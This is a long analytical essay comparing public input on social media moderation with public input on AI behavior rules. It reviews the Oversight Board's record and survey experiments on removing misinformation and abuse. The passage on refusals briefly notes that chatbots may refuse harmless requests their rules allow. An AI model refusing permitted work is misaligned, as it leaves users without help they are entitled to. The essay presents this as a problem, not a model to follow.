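# What Social Media Content Moderation Suggests About Public Influence on AI Behavior Rules

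## What is being compared, and what counts as permissive?

Social media companies and AI companies both write rules about speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has rules on what its users may post. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have rules on what their systems will do and say. The companies mostly write these rules alone, but they have sometimes involved outsiders by polling the public, convening groups of citizens or giving hard cases to a panel of experts. Social media has the longer history of this, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether the rules for AI systems would allow more or less if people outside the companies had more say.

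### What a platform can do to a post

Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, limit, label or leave up what users post, and to penalize accounts. Removing a post is called a takedown, and keeping it online after a complaint or review is called a leave-up. Short of removing a post, a platform can show it to fewer people, put a warning screen over it, or attach a label. Meta has labeled billions of pieces of manipulated content, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a five-year retrospective by the Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews Meta's decisions. Platforms penalize accounts through strikes, which are recorded violations that lead to restrictions on what the user can do. Since early 2025, Meta has let people who commit a first, non-severe violation avoid the strike by completing an educational exercise.

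The company writes the rules (Meta calls its rules the Community Standards), and software and human reviewers apply them to billions of posts a day. This combination can multiply mistakes. When a Meta reviewer judges that an image breaks the rules, Meta adds it to a bank, and software then removes every copy it finds, regardless of who posts it. In 2022 the Board dealt with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that had been added to such a bank by mistake, so software automatically repeated one reviewer's error. Users can appeal to the company, and in February 2024 Meta counted more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. Only a tiny fraction of disputes can reach an outside reviewer.

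Actual practice also differs from the written rules on purpose. Meta's "newsworthiness" allowance lets a post that breaks the rules stay up because the public has an interest in seeing it. The Board used the allowance to restore a post showing the assassination of a mayoral candidate in Mexico, though someone who had read only the Community Standards would have expected Meta to take it down.

### What an AI developer's rules look like

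AI behavior rules are a developer's written norms for what its AI system will do, decline to do, or say with a caveat. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it describes as a formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI announced the latest revision on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

In one of that revision's worked examples, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travelers qualify for an exception. The French technology site Clubic reports in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* that ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

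Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). It relies mostly on principles and the reasons for them, but it also contains some hard constraints, which are rules that no user instruction can override. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, a Bloomberg report (Azar, 2026), gives the ban on helping with bioweapons as an example.

A refusal is an AI system's failure to carry out a request because of its rules or training. The definition includes training because a model can depart from the document its developer wrote. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude's outputs in *Claude’s new constitution*, its announcement of the document. So a chatbot may refuse a harmless request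 that the rules allow, much as Meta's software kept deleting a harmless cartoon, or it may carry out a request that the rules forbid.

Refusals also vary in degree. In the airline case, ChatGPT rejects one method but still helps with the task. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the refusal style in the Spec to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can and is open about where it stops. A count of flat refusals would miss most of this variation.

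### Three kinds of outside influence

People say "public input" about at least three different things, and the differences matter a lot for what follows.

Surveys are the cheapest form of public input to run. They measure the opinions people already hold, or form on the spot when a researcher asks. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it adopted some changes where they did not. The respondents only gave their opinions, and OpenAI decided what to do about them.

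Citizens who deliberate or vote, unlike survey respondents, make a choice together. The organizers of a citizens' assembly typically choose its members by lot, give them briefing papers and experts to question, and have them debate before settling on recommendations. An answer given after a weekend of debate measures something different from a ten-second survey response, even if the person chooses "remove" both times. A vote without deliberation, such as a referendum among a platform's users, is different again because the result depends heavily on who turns out.

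Expert bodies decide particular disputes by applying a written standard, and they give reasons. Their members don't have to follow the majority, and a human rights standard will sometimes require them to go against it. They also know more about each case than a survey respondent does, because they can ask the company why it acted, consult people who know the local language and politics, and read comments from the public. But they see only cases that somebody thought worth disputing.

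The best-known such body is the Oversight Board, which Meta announced in 2018 and which has issued decisions since January 2021. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust and cannot take back money already committed because it dislikes a ruling. The members are unelected experts from around the world who serve fixed terms. When they find that Meta was wrong, they can reverse its decision by ordering it to restore a post it took down or remove one it left up, and Meta has promised to comply. They also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but may reject them. The Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations.

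"Quasi-public" seems about right for the Board, if the term means a body outside government that gives published reasons for decisions it makes on behalf of users or the public. The Board publishes its reasoning, takes public comments and claims to act for Meta's users. A skeptic can still call it an elaborate form of self-regulation, because those users did not pick the members and cannot dismiss them, and the money comes from the company under review. Meta also keeps control over how widely a ruling applies. Under the Board's 2022 bylaws, Meta determined whether a decision about one post extended to identical posts elsewhere. The skeptic's objection is stronger against any claim that the Board expresses what the public wants than against the claim that it is independent of Meta in individual cases, since Meta can lose those cases and has to act on the result.

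### Looser or tighter than what?

Here, "permissive" and "restrictive" describe a change in what a company allows, not a property of the body that influences it. A permissive influence leads the company to allow more than it did before the body acted, and a restrictive influence leads it to allow less. The baseline is the rule or practice in force before the body acted.

Suppose a review body has one fixed standard for threats: a post should come down if a reasonable reader would fear that somebody might act on it. It reviews the same four posts on two platforms, one with strict rules and one with lax rules.

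| Post | The body's standard | Strict platform | Lax platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song lyric that wishes a minister dead | Leave up | Removes | Leaves up |
| A crowd chanting "death to the minister" | Leave up | Removes | Leaves up |
| A photo of the minister's front door, captioned "we know when you get home" | Remove | Removes | Leaves up |
| "I will shoot the minister at Friday's rally" | Remove | Removes | Removes |

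The body's opinion of each post is the same on both platforms. On the strict platform, it reverses two takedowns, which restores both posts. On the lax platform, it reverses one decision to leave a post up, so that post is removed. Someone who saw only the strict platform's reversals would think the body favors free expression, while someone who saw only the lax platform's reversal would call it a censor.

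More generally, the body restores posts that the baseline removes but the body's standard would allow, and takes down posts that the baseline allows but the body's standard would remove. Both kinds of post can exist, so a body can loosen and tighten the same rulebook at once.

Something like this happened with Meta's real rules on threats. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta treated the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" as a threat against the country's Supreme Leader. The words can mean "death to Khamenei", but the Board argued that protesters were using them as political rhetoric, closer to "down with Khamenei", and Meta changed course. In a case about a human rights defender in Peru, the Board's complaint ran the other way: Meta was at risk of leaving up veiled threats, and needed to put more resources into spotting them. The Board describes its aim in this area as separating threats that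 carry a real-world risk from harsh language that people use figuratively. That one aim would produce both results. (The description is the Board's own, written in a report on its achievements, so its consistency deserves some suspicion.)

Counting decisions is a poor way to measure influence. After Meta changed its approach to the Iranian slogan, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The Board also persuaded Meta to stop automatically removing posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", next to the name of a person or group on Meta's list of dangerous ones. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. These are before-and-after figures, so events in the news could account for part of the increases. But each change covers far more speech than a ruling that restores a single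 post, and a tally of rulings would count them all equally.

The definition also leaves out how much people end up saying. The Board argues that threats against dissidents, particularly from people in authority, frighten others into silence, so removing the threats can widen debate. That may well be true, but removing such a post is still restrictive because the rule now allows less. Whether people say more as a result is a separate empirical question.

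The baseline is harder to identify for AI systems because developers keep changing it, in both directions. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, OpenAI promised users more freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". That December, it added principles for users under 18, which include refusing to take part in violent or sexualized roleplay with them. An outside body that had recommended those principles in November 2025 would have counted as restrictive, but the same advice in January 2026 would have changed nothing because OpenAI had already adopted them.

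It can even be unclear whether a change makes the rules more or less permissive. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi points out that the October 2026 revision moved a principle about controlling an agent's side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to a level that users can override. On paper this is more permissive, but he also reports an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that the move made no functional difference, given what users could already do. Other rules are not obviously permissive or restrictive. Under the same revision, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision should get the arguments of both supporters and critics. This rule shapes the answer without making any topic more or less available.

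Whether public influence makes rules more permissive depends on the rules it starts from, and two opposite inferences from social media to AI overlook this. In survey experiments, people often choose to remove harmful or false posts, so a public with more influence over AI systems would presumably ask for more refusals. But respondents who pick "remove" may not know what the platform already does with such posts, and may be endorsing the current rule rather than asking for a stricter one. The Oversight Board is known for restoring posts that Meta took down, so an independent reviewer of AI behavior rules would presumably remove needless refusals. But the Board's restorations are departures from Meta's rules and mistakes, and an AI developer could easily start with different ones.

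## When do people want false posts removed?

The claim that the public would remove more posts than platforms do rests mostly on survey experiments, so the exact questions matter. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to act as moderators and judge false or misleading posts.

### Sixteen cases each

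The researchers recruited 2,564 people in the United States through the polling firm Ipsos between October 18 and December 3, 2021. This was less than a year after the attack on the US Capitol, and by then most big platforms had promised to remove or limit false claims about COVID-19. The sample resembled the US population fairly well, though it had too few Hispanics and Republicans and too many independents and highly educated people.

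Each respondent judged 16 invented cases, four each on election denial, claims against vaccines, Holocaust denial and climate change denial. Each case described somebody who had shared false or misleading posts, and what happened as a result. The researchers also varied who the person was, which party they supported, how many followers they had, whether the information was completely false or only misleading, whether the offense was their first or a repeat, and how much harm followed. There were 1,728 possible cases.

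Respondents then answered two questions about each case. For "What would you do with the posts?" they could choose to remove them or do nothing. For the account, they could do nothing, issue a warning, or suspend it temporarily or indefinitely. After dropping missing answers, Kozyreva and colleagues had 40,845 evaluations.

| Topic | Chose to remove the posts | Chose to suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
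| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |
| Anti-vaccination claims | 66% | 44% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |

A majority favored removing the post on every topic, but suspending the account, either temporarily or indefinitely, got a majority only for Holocaust denial, and a narrow one. The most popular single answer about the account was a warning.

Respondents chose to remove the posts 66% of the time but to take some action against the account 78% of the time, according to the Max Planck Society's *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation*, the press release about the study. In at least 12% of cases, then, respondents left the posts up but still wanted to warn or suspend the person who wrote them, so choosing to "do nothing" about the posts didn't always mean they thought nothing was wrong.

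### How to measure what moved people

This is a conjoint experiment, a survey experiment that varies several features of a case at random to measure how each affects the decision. Random assignment separates features that tend to occur together on a real platform. For example, a famous account may also be a repeat offender whose posts do more damage, so a researcher who looked only at real takedowns could not easily tell which of these mattered.

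Suppose we want to know how much severe harm matters. We first collect all the cases in which the posts led to severe harm, and all the cases in which they led to none. Because the computer drew the other features at random, both piles contain roughly the same mix of first offenses, large accounts and so on. We then work out what share of each pile respondents chose to remove, and subtract:

effect of severe harm = (share removed when harm is severe) − (share removed when there is no harm)

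The result is the *average marginal component effect*, which is the change in the probability of removal when one feature switches from a reference level to another, averaged over all combinations of the other features. In the table above, respondents removed 71% of Holocaust denial and 58% of climate change denial, so switching the topic from climate change denial to Holocaust denial has an effect of 13 percentage points.

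These were the three features that mattered most:

| Change in the case | Effect on removing the posts | Effect on suspending the account |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change denial → Holocaust denial | +13 points | +16 points |
| No harm → severe harm | +9 points | +19 points |
| First offense → repeated offense | +4 points | +17 points |
| All three, added up | +26 points | +52 points |

The last row compares a mild case with a grave one. In the mild case, someone denies climate change for the first time and no harm results. In the grave case, a repeat offender denies the Holocaust, and several anti-Semitic attacks follow, injuring two people and killing one.

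We can also use these differences to roughly estimate the rates themselves. The 58% removal rate for climate change denial is an average that includes repeat offenses and harmful outcomes, so the rate for the mild case must be lower. If each level of a feature came up equally often, and medium harm had an effect between zero and that of severe harm, respondents would remove the posts about 50–53% of the time in the mild case and 76–79% in the grave case. By the same arithmetic, they would suspend the account about 14–20% of the time in the mild case and 66–72% in the grave case.

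The totals in the table are approximations, because adding effects assumes that they don't interact, meaning that each change has the same effect whatever the rest of the case looks like. If, for example, severe harm raised removal by 14 points for one topic and by 4 points for another, the average effect of 9 points would be wrong for both. In the actual experiment, medium harm made people more likely to remove posts on three of the topics but had no effect for election denial. The "medium harm" for that topic was a nonviolent demonstration, which 69% of respondents rated as not at all severe or only slightly severe.

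Still, the contrast between the two columns is large enough that some error would not erase it. People seem to treat suspension as a punishment, weighing what the person did before and what the post led to, but both matter much less when they decide whether to remove a post. By the estimate above, around half of respondents would remove a post denying climate change even if it was a first offense and did no harm, which suggests that many people consider it enough that a post is false or misleading.

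Other features mattered little. Respondents were about as willing to remove misleading posts as completely false ones, and they were no more willing to remove posts from accounts that supported the opposing party. The number of followers had little effect overall, partly because people disagreed about how it should count. Those who prioritized free expression were less likely to remove posts from accounts with a large following, while those who prioritized fighting misinformation were more likely to.

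### Why do Democrats and Republicans disagree?

Responses differed widely by party, which the averages don't show. Only a small minority of Democrats left misinformation up. Republicans split almost evenly on three of the topics, and on climate change denial most of them preferred to do nothing. Independents were in between.

Kozyreva and colleagues also asked people whether protecting freedom of expression or preventing the spread of disinformation was more important if they had to choose. Overall, 47% chose freedom of expression, including 64% of Republicans, while 66% of Democrats chose preventing disinformation. This is much closer than the 66% to 34% split on actual posts, so some people who put free expression first in the abstract must still have removed a fair number of posts. Most people who put free expression first removed posts denying the Holocaust.

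(I wouldn't lean heavily on the 47%, because answers to such questions seem to depend on the setting. In a poll described in Tech Policy Press' *Seeing Rising Election Misinformation, Americans Say Social Media Platforms May Bear Responsibility*, the question was about what companies should prioritize "in the event of a contested election", and only 29% of voters chose expression. The samples differ as well as the wording, so we can't say how much of the drop is due to the mention of an election.)

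The party gap may exist because Democrats and Republicans disagree about what is false. Toward the end of the survey, 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump. People who think a post is true have no reason to want it removed as misinformation, whatever their views on free speech.

Differing beliefs about the facts don't seem to fully explain the party gap. Only about 5% of respondents, regardless of party, denied that the Holocaust happened, yet the gap on Holocaust denial was about 30 points. Kozyreva and colleagues also compared only people with accurate beliefs about each topic, and Republicans were still less willing than Democrats to act.

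Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, went at this question more directly. They distinguish three possible sources of the disagreement:

- a *fact gap*, where partisans disagree about what is false;
- *party promotion*, where they want to keep falsehoods that help their own side;
- a *preference gap*, where they disagree about whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all, even when they agree that something is false and whichever side it helps.

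In the summer of 2021, the researchers showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each, one favoring the respondent's own party and one favoring the opposing party, and told them that third-party fact-checkers had established that both were false. One headline that favored Republicans, for instance, claimed that Joe Biden had violated his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Telling people that the headlines were false should shrink the fact gap. Comparing responses to the two headlines measures party promotion, and any remaining difference between the parties is the preference gap.

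Democrats said the company should remove the headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34% of the time. When asked whether removal would be censorship, 29% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said yes. Democrats were somewhat more lenient toward headlines that suited their own party, wanting to remove 64% of them, compared with 75% of those that suited Republicans. Republicans were equally reluctant to remove either kind.

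People didn't entirely believe the fact-checkers. They rated about 20% of the headlines as somewhat or very accurate despite the notice, and rated headlines that suited their own side as more accurate, so the fact gap remained. Appel and colleagues tried to account for this in three ways. First, they looked only at respondents who agreed that the headline was inaccurate, and Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. They then looked only at eight headlines that both parties rated as inaccurate to a similar degree, and got much the same result. Finally, they estimated that belief in the headlines accounted for about 62% of Democrats' leniency toward those that favored their own party, but for only a small part of the gap between the parties in support for removal.

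None of these checks is conclusive. People who accept a fact-check against their own side may be unusual in other ways, and eight headlines is a small sample. But the checks have different weaknesses, and their results agree with each other and with the result on Holocaust denial. I therefore think most of the party gap on these headlines comes from differences in what people want platforms to do with falsehoods.

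It is less clear whether this is a difference in *values*. Appel and colleagues point out that people may pick up their views on moderation from politicians they trust, and their experiment can't distinguish this from deeper commitments. They cite research by Lindner and Nosek from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were keener to protect free speech. More recent polling also suggests that these views can change. In Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025), 58% of Democrats wanted the government to restrict false information online, down from 70% in 2023, while Republicans went from 39% to 43%. Across four Pew surveys since 2018, Democratic support was highest while Biden was president and lowest while Trump was. That needn't be hypocrisy, since it is reasonable to care about who would be doing the restricting.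 But it does mean that Democrats' greater support for removal reflects the political moment as well as the group.

### Does the public want stricter rules?

Stephan Lewandowsky, a co-author of the Kozyreva study, said in the press release that free speech absolutists such as Elon Musk are "out of touch with public opinion". That seems right to me as a reply to absolutism. Majorities favored removal on all four topics, which is strong evidence against the claim that Americans want platforms to leave everything up. But it doesn't follow that the public would tighten a company's rules.

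The researchers told respondents what harm had followed from the posts. A real moderator usually has to decide before any harm has happened, and even afterwards it can be very hard to show that a particular post caused a particular attack. Kozyreva and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. I think it matters a great deal for suspensions, where severe harm made a difference of 19 points, but less for removals, since respondents also chose to remove many posts that had done no harm.

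For removals, I'm more worried that respondents knew the posts were false or misleading. Much of the difficulty in moderating misinformation lies in finding out what is false, and the experiment skips this step. The results give some indication of how it would affect decisions, since respondents whose own beliefs on a topic were wrong or uncertain were far less likely to remove posts about it. A respondent judging one clearly described case also doesn't have to consider the true posts that the same rule would remove by mistake, whereas a platform using software to apply the rule to millions of posts would certainly remove some. On the other hand, respondents hardly distinguished between misleading and completely false posts. A rule based on their preferences might therefore be broader than one aimed only at outright falsehoods, which counts in favor of the "restrictive" reading.

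The choice of topics also matters. The false headlines in the Appel study were ordinary political attacks with no stated consequences. If we give the two parties equal weight, respondents wanted to remove only about half of them (the average of 69% and 34%). The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in other ways, such as the treatment of independents. But I'd expect a survey that asked about ordinary falsehoods to find less support for removal than one that asked about the Holocaust.

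People who wanted a warning label had to choose between removing the posts and doing nothing, and we don't know which most of them chose. A label option would probably have lowered the number of takedowns, since a US convenience sample in *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2026) preferred labels to removal. It would probably also have raised the number of posts that people wanted the platform to do something about. In at least 12% of cases, people spared the posts but still acted against the account, which suggests that some who chose "do nothing" would have chosen a label.

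I think the most serious objection is that respondents were mostly agreeing with rules that platforms already had. Kozyreva and colleagues deliberately picked topics on which major platforms had policies. For example, Meta had stopped allowing Holocaust denial in 2020, so a respondent who voted in late 2021 to remove it was agreeing with Meta's existing rule. Climate change denial may be an exception, though it had the weakest majority for removal, at 58%. The Google policy that the researchers cite covered only advertising, and Pinterest's broader policy was newer still, so respondents who would remove ordinary posts were probably asking for more than most platforms did.

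The same answers could also produce different rules, depending on how a public body counted them. It would remove all four kinds of post if it went by a simple majority of these respondents, but only Holocaust denial if it required separate majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

### Other countries and later years

The later studies closest to this experiment mostly apply its approach to hateful posts. *Illusory interparty disagreement* reused the experiment's question about what to do with the posts, with a new US sample in December 2023. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) found that in Germany and the United States, the type and severity of the message mattered more than its context. These studies can help show whether severity matters elsewhere, but not whether people would still remove the same false posts.

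The best evidence on misinformation from outside the United States comes from a ten-country survey conducted in October and November 2024 and reported in *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025). Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0, a platform that moderation had made completely free of misinformation, to 10, a platform where users could post anything. Most leaned toward the misinformation-free end. The United States was an outlier, with more people at the unrestricted end and fewer who wanted strong protection. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) also found comparatively low American support for moderating a hateful post.

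If we take this at face value, an experiment on Americans probably understates how much false content people in many other countries would remove. I'd be cautious about that conclusion, because no company can offer a platform completely free of misinformation, and the question leaves out the legitimate posts that would be lost in the attempt. I'd expect few people to turn down a perfect result with no downside. The United States also isn't always the country that most favors free speech. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean a stronger preference for free speech over protection from harm, the American average was 42.4, Sweden's was 37.4, and South Africa's was the highest at 56.3. People also disagreed a lot within each country, so a national average is a poor guide to what a particular group of citizens would decide.

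American opinion has also shifted modestly since 2021. In Pew's 2025 survey of 5,123 adults, 60% wanted technology companies to take steps to restrict false information online, even if it limited freedom of information, down from 65% in 2023. Support fell from 81% to 73% among Democrats and stayed at about 47% among Republicans. The 60% isn't directly comparable to the 66% in the Kozyreva experiment, because taking "steps" can mean much less than removal.

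Meanwhile, some platforms have changed their rules by much more than the equivalent of a five-point shift in opinion. Musk scrapped Twitter's policy on COVID-19 misinformation after he took over the company, so a user who has wanted anti-vaccination falsehoods removed since 2021 used to agree with the company's policy and now wants a stricter one.

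## Do people want abuse removed, and do they prefer milder measures?

In the misinformation experiments, respondents often chose removal. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans a similar question about abuse, but also offered milder options than removal. Only 7% of respondents would have removed an insulting post, and 13% a threatening one.

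### Insults, intolerance and threats

The researchers distinguish three kinds of toxic speech. *Incivility* is mostly a matter of tone, such as swearing or name-calling. *Intolerance* attacks a group's rights or place in public life, and it can be polite. In a *violent threat*, the writer says they mean to hurt somebody.

In July and October 2022, researchers showed 5,130 people one post each. In the experiment about billionaires, the mildest post complained about the endless coverage of billionaires and their lifestyles. An uncivil version added an obscenity, and an intolerant version said that billionaires should keep quiet and that society should abolish them. In a threatening version, the writer promised to punch any billionaire they met. Two parallel experiments used posts about LGBTQ people and about a pickup driver with "Jesus saves" bumper stickers. A comparison group read a harmless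 remark about a film.

Respondents then picked one thing for the platform to do. The supplement to *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* gives the results, pooled across the three targets:

| Type of post | Leave it | Add a warning label | Show it to fewer people | Remove it | Suspend the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 68% | 19% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
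| Intolerant | 69% | 17% | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| Threatening | 46% | 22% | 5% | 13% | 13% |

Among people who wanted the platform to act, a label was the most popular choice for all three types. People who chose suspension presumably wanted the post removed too, but even counting them, only 26% wanted threats removed.

Respondents were more lenient than the platforms' own rules. Twitter's policy at the time prohibited users from stating an intention to hurt a person or group, and Pradel and colleagues say the threatening posts in their study would clearly have broken the big platforms' rules. Yet almost three quarters of respondents chose an option that kept the threat online. A platform that followed their preferences would have loosened its rule, which is the opposite of what people usually infer from the misinformation surveys.

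But the threats were fairly mild. Only 48% of respondents chose "threatening" as the word that best described the threatening post, while 29% chose "uncivil". Someone who reads "I'll punch them in the face" as bluster has little reason to remove it as a threat. Pradel and colleagues acknowledge that much of what appears online is far worse than anything they used, so we can't infer from this result how people would treat a credible death threat.

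The sample was also unrepresentative. It came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and was younger than the US population and much more Democratic (55% Democrats and 18% Republicans). But Democrats generally want more moderation, so a politically balanced sample would probably have been even more lenient.

### How much does the target matter?

Responses differed greatly between the three targets, which the pooled figures don't show. Each cell below gives the share of respondents who wanted the platform to take any action, with the share who chose removal or suspension in brackets.

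| Type of post | About LGBTQ people | About the Christian driver | About billionaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 23% (5%) | 9% (2%) | 3% (0%) |
| Uncivil | 44% (15%) | 31% (7%) | 19% (4%) |
| Intolerant | 51% (18%) | 31% (10%) | 12% (2%) |
| Threatening | 80% (52%) | 45% (14%) | 34% (9%) |

Only a threat against LGBTQ people produced a majority for removal or suspension, and a very narrow one. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because that threat included a slur and the other two didn't. The uncivil posts make a fairer comparison, since the ones about gay people and billionaires ended with the same obscenity, and 44% of respondents wanted action on the first against 19% on the second. Nearly a quarter even wanted the platform to do something about a post that politely asked Hollywood to stop pushing stories about gay couples. (The three targets had separate groups of respondents,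 so some of the gap could come from differences between the groups, though they had similar backgrounds.)

Munzert and colleagues found that the target mattered less. In early 2019, they showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented posts each. The posts used the same insults and threats against women, Muslim immigrants and political camps, which avoids the wording problem. On a 100-point scale of how hateful people found the posts, calls for extreme violence scored 42 points higher than moderate discrimination. Changing the target from conservatives to Muslim immigrants added 7 points, and changing it to women added 4.

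Theocharis and colleagues describe the wider literature on how much the target matters as mixed. They cite work by Rasmussen in which people of both parties were more willing to restrict extreme or threatening speech, regardless of the target. All of these studies find that severity matters. The target's importance seems to depend on which groups the researchers compare. Billionaires are an extreme case, and Pradel and colleagues chose them partly because hardly any respondent would ever get close enough to one to carry out the threat.

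Both experiments included a threat about punching people in the face, but the results look very different. In the Munzert study, up to 52% of people wanted to delete the statement that women should be punched in the face. In the Pradel study, only 14% chose removal or suspension when the target was the Christian driver, and 9% when the target was billionaires.

The available options could explain much of this gap. Munzert and colleagues let people tick several sanctions, but the list had no warning label and no way to show the post to fewer people. If everyone in the Pradel study who chose one of those two measures had chosen to delete the post instead, support for removal or suspension would have been 45% for the driver and 34% for billionaires. These figures are upper limits, since some of those people would surely have left the post alone if they hadn't had the milder options. The rest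 of the gap would have to come from the target or from other differences between the studies.

### Americans, Germans and partisans

Respondents in the Munzert study wanted the platform to take no action on 47% of the posts in the United States and 37% in Germany. They were more willing to act against the post than to punish its author offline. They wanted the author to lose their job in about 4% of cases, and to go to prison in 2% of cases in the United States and 4% in Germany. Fines were more popular, with Germans choosing one for 21% of the posts and Americans for 9%. German courts can already fine people for insults and incitement, so German respondents may have been endorsing their own law, much as Americans in 2021 endorsed existing platform rules on Holocaust denial. This is only a guess, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

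Answers also depended on how the researchers introduced the task. Americans who first read about civil liberties groups campaigning against online censorship were 7 percentage points more likely to want no platform action. That introduction had no detectable effect on the actions Germans chose, and an introduction about government plans to regulate hate speech didn't change the actions chosen in either country. Across the two countries combined, though, both introductions made people rate the posts as slightly less offensive and hateful.

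Judging the posts also changed respondents' views. After the first post, they found later ones less hateful but became more inclined to delete them. Those who judged all eight were about 8 points less likely to agree that people should be able to express unpopular opinions that others find deeply offensive. A citizens' panel that spent a weekend reading abuse might therefore end up stricter than the public it came from, though the experiment measured only the immediate effect.

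It's less clear whether people go easier on abuse from their own side. According to a University of Mannheim press release, people tolerate more hate speech from their own ideological group, and Munzert says there is no social consensus on which to base generally accepted decisions. In the study itself, however, the bias was statistically significant only in the American sample.

Pradel and colleagues found little partisan favoritism even among Americans. In a second study, 3,734 people saw an attack on either a Democrat or a Republican. Republicans didn't want more moderation when the victim was a Republican than when the victim was a Democrat. Democrats showed some favoritism, but even when the victim was a Republican, they were about 6 points more likely than Republicans to want action. As in the misinformation experiments, the parties mostly disagreed about how much to moderate.

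Democrats were 45 points more likely than Republicans to want action on the intolerant post about gay people, while the corresponding gap for billionaires was about 1 point. A public body with equal numbers from each party might agree fairly easily about abuse of billionaires but split over abuse of gay people.

### What happens when people can choose a label?

People may want a label *instead of* removal, or they may want labels on posts that they would otherwise have left alone.

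*Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick, 2023) gives evidence both that people want removal and that they prefer milder measures. The researchers had 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, rate 368 real news articles. To balance the ratings politically, they collected 18 per article from liberals, 18 from conservatives and 18 from everyone else. Each rater first had to search for other evidence about the story and submit a link to it. They then scored how misleading the article was, and how much harm would follow if people were misinformed about its topic. Finally, they said whether platforms should inform readers that the article was misleading, reduce its distribution, remove it, do any combination of these, or do nothing.

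| Action | Share of all ratings in favor | Articles with a majority in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Inform readers | 34% | 104 of 368 |
| Reduce distribution | 27% | 70 of 368 |
| Remove | 12% | 12 of 368 |

Whenever a majority of raters wanted to reduce an article's distribution, a majority also wanted to inform readers about it. Raters seem to have treated the actions as a scale of severity, from informing readers to removing the article.

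The 12% isn't comparable with the 66% removal rate in the Kozyreva experiment because many of the articles were accurate. But four journalists also rated the articles and considered about 90 of them seriously misleading, with an average score above 5 out of 7. Even if all 12 articles that a majority wanted to remove were among those 90, they would make up only about one in seven. In the Kozyreva experiment, where majorities favored removal, people were judging more serious topics and didn't have the option of choosing a label.

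Raters often disagreed about individual articles. For 146 articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a label, and for 110, between 30% and 70% wanted reduced distribution. Only one article had more than 70% support for removal. Ideology doesn't fully explain the disagreement. About a fifth of liberals typically disagreed with the liberal majority on whether to inform readers or reduce distribution, and conservatives were at least as divided.

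If a platform had removed only the 12 articles that a majority wanted removed, it would have gone against the wishes of 11.05% of raters on the average article. If it had removed nothing, the figure would have been 11.85%. So a platform that wanted to upset as few of these raters as possible would have gained almost nothing by removing articles.

Liberals and conservatives wanted action about equally often, unlike in the surveys where Democrats favored removal much more than Republicans did. The choice of articles may be one reason, because each group was more willing to act against the other side's sources. A set with more conservative sources could have made liberals look stricter overall. Looking for evidence before answering may also have narrowed the gap, and the conservatives who do paid tasks on Mechanical Turk may not be typical of conservatives.

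Most raters wanted warnings even on some articles that were accurate or satirical. One article accurately described an event at which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg consulted a printed copy of the Constitution before answering a question about the 14th Amendment, though it added some political commentary. Only 16% of raters wanted to remove it, but 77% wanted platforms to tell readers it was misleading. For an invented Bill Clinton quotation from The Babylon Bee, a satire site, 38% wanted removal and 78% wanted a warning.

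Labels can therefore make a platform more permissive, when they replace removal, or more restrictive, when they are added to posts the platform used to leave alone. A warning on an accurate story about Ginsburg is an example of the second, although everyone can still read the story. AI developers face a similar choice, since a caveat can replace a refusal or clutter an answer the system would have given anyway.

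### Misleading and offensive search results

People are much more willing to remove content when the question is general. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search*, Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2023) surveyed 398 US adults on August 22, 2022, with a sample matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked how search engines should treat websites with "misleading content" and websites with content some users find offensive or disturbing. Respondents rated their support for each measure separately.

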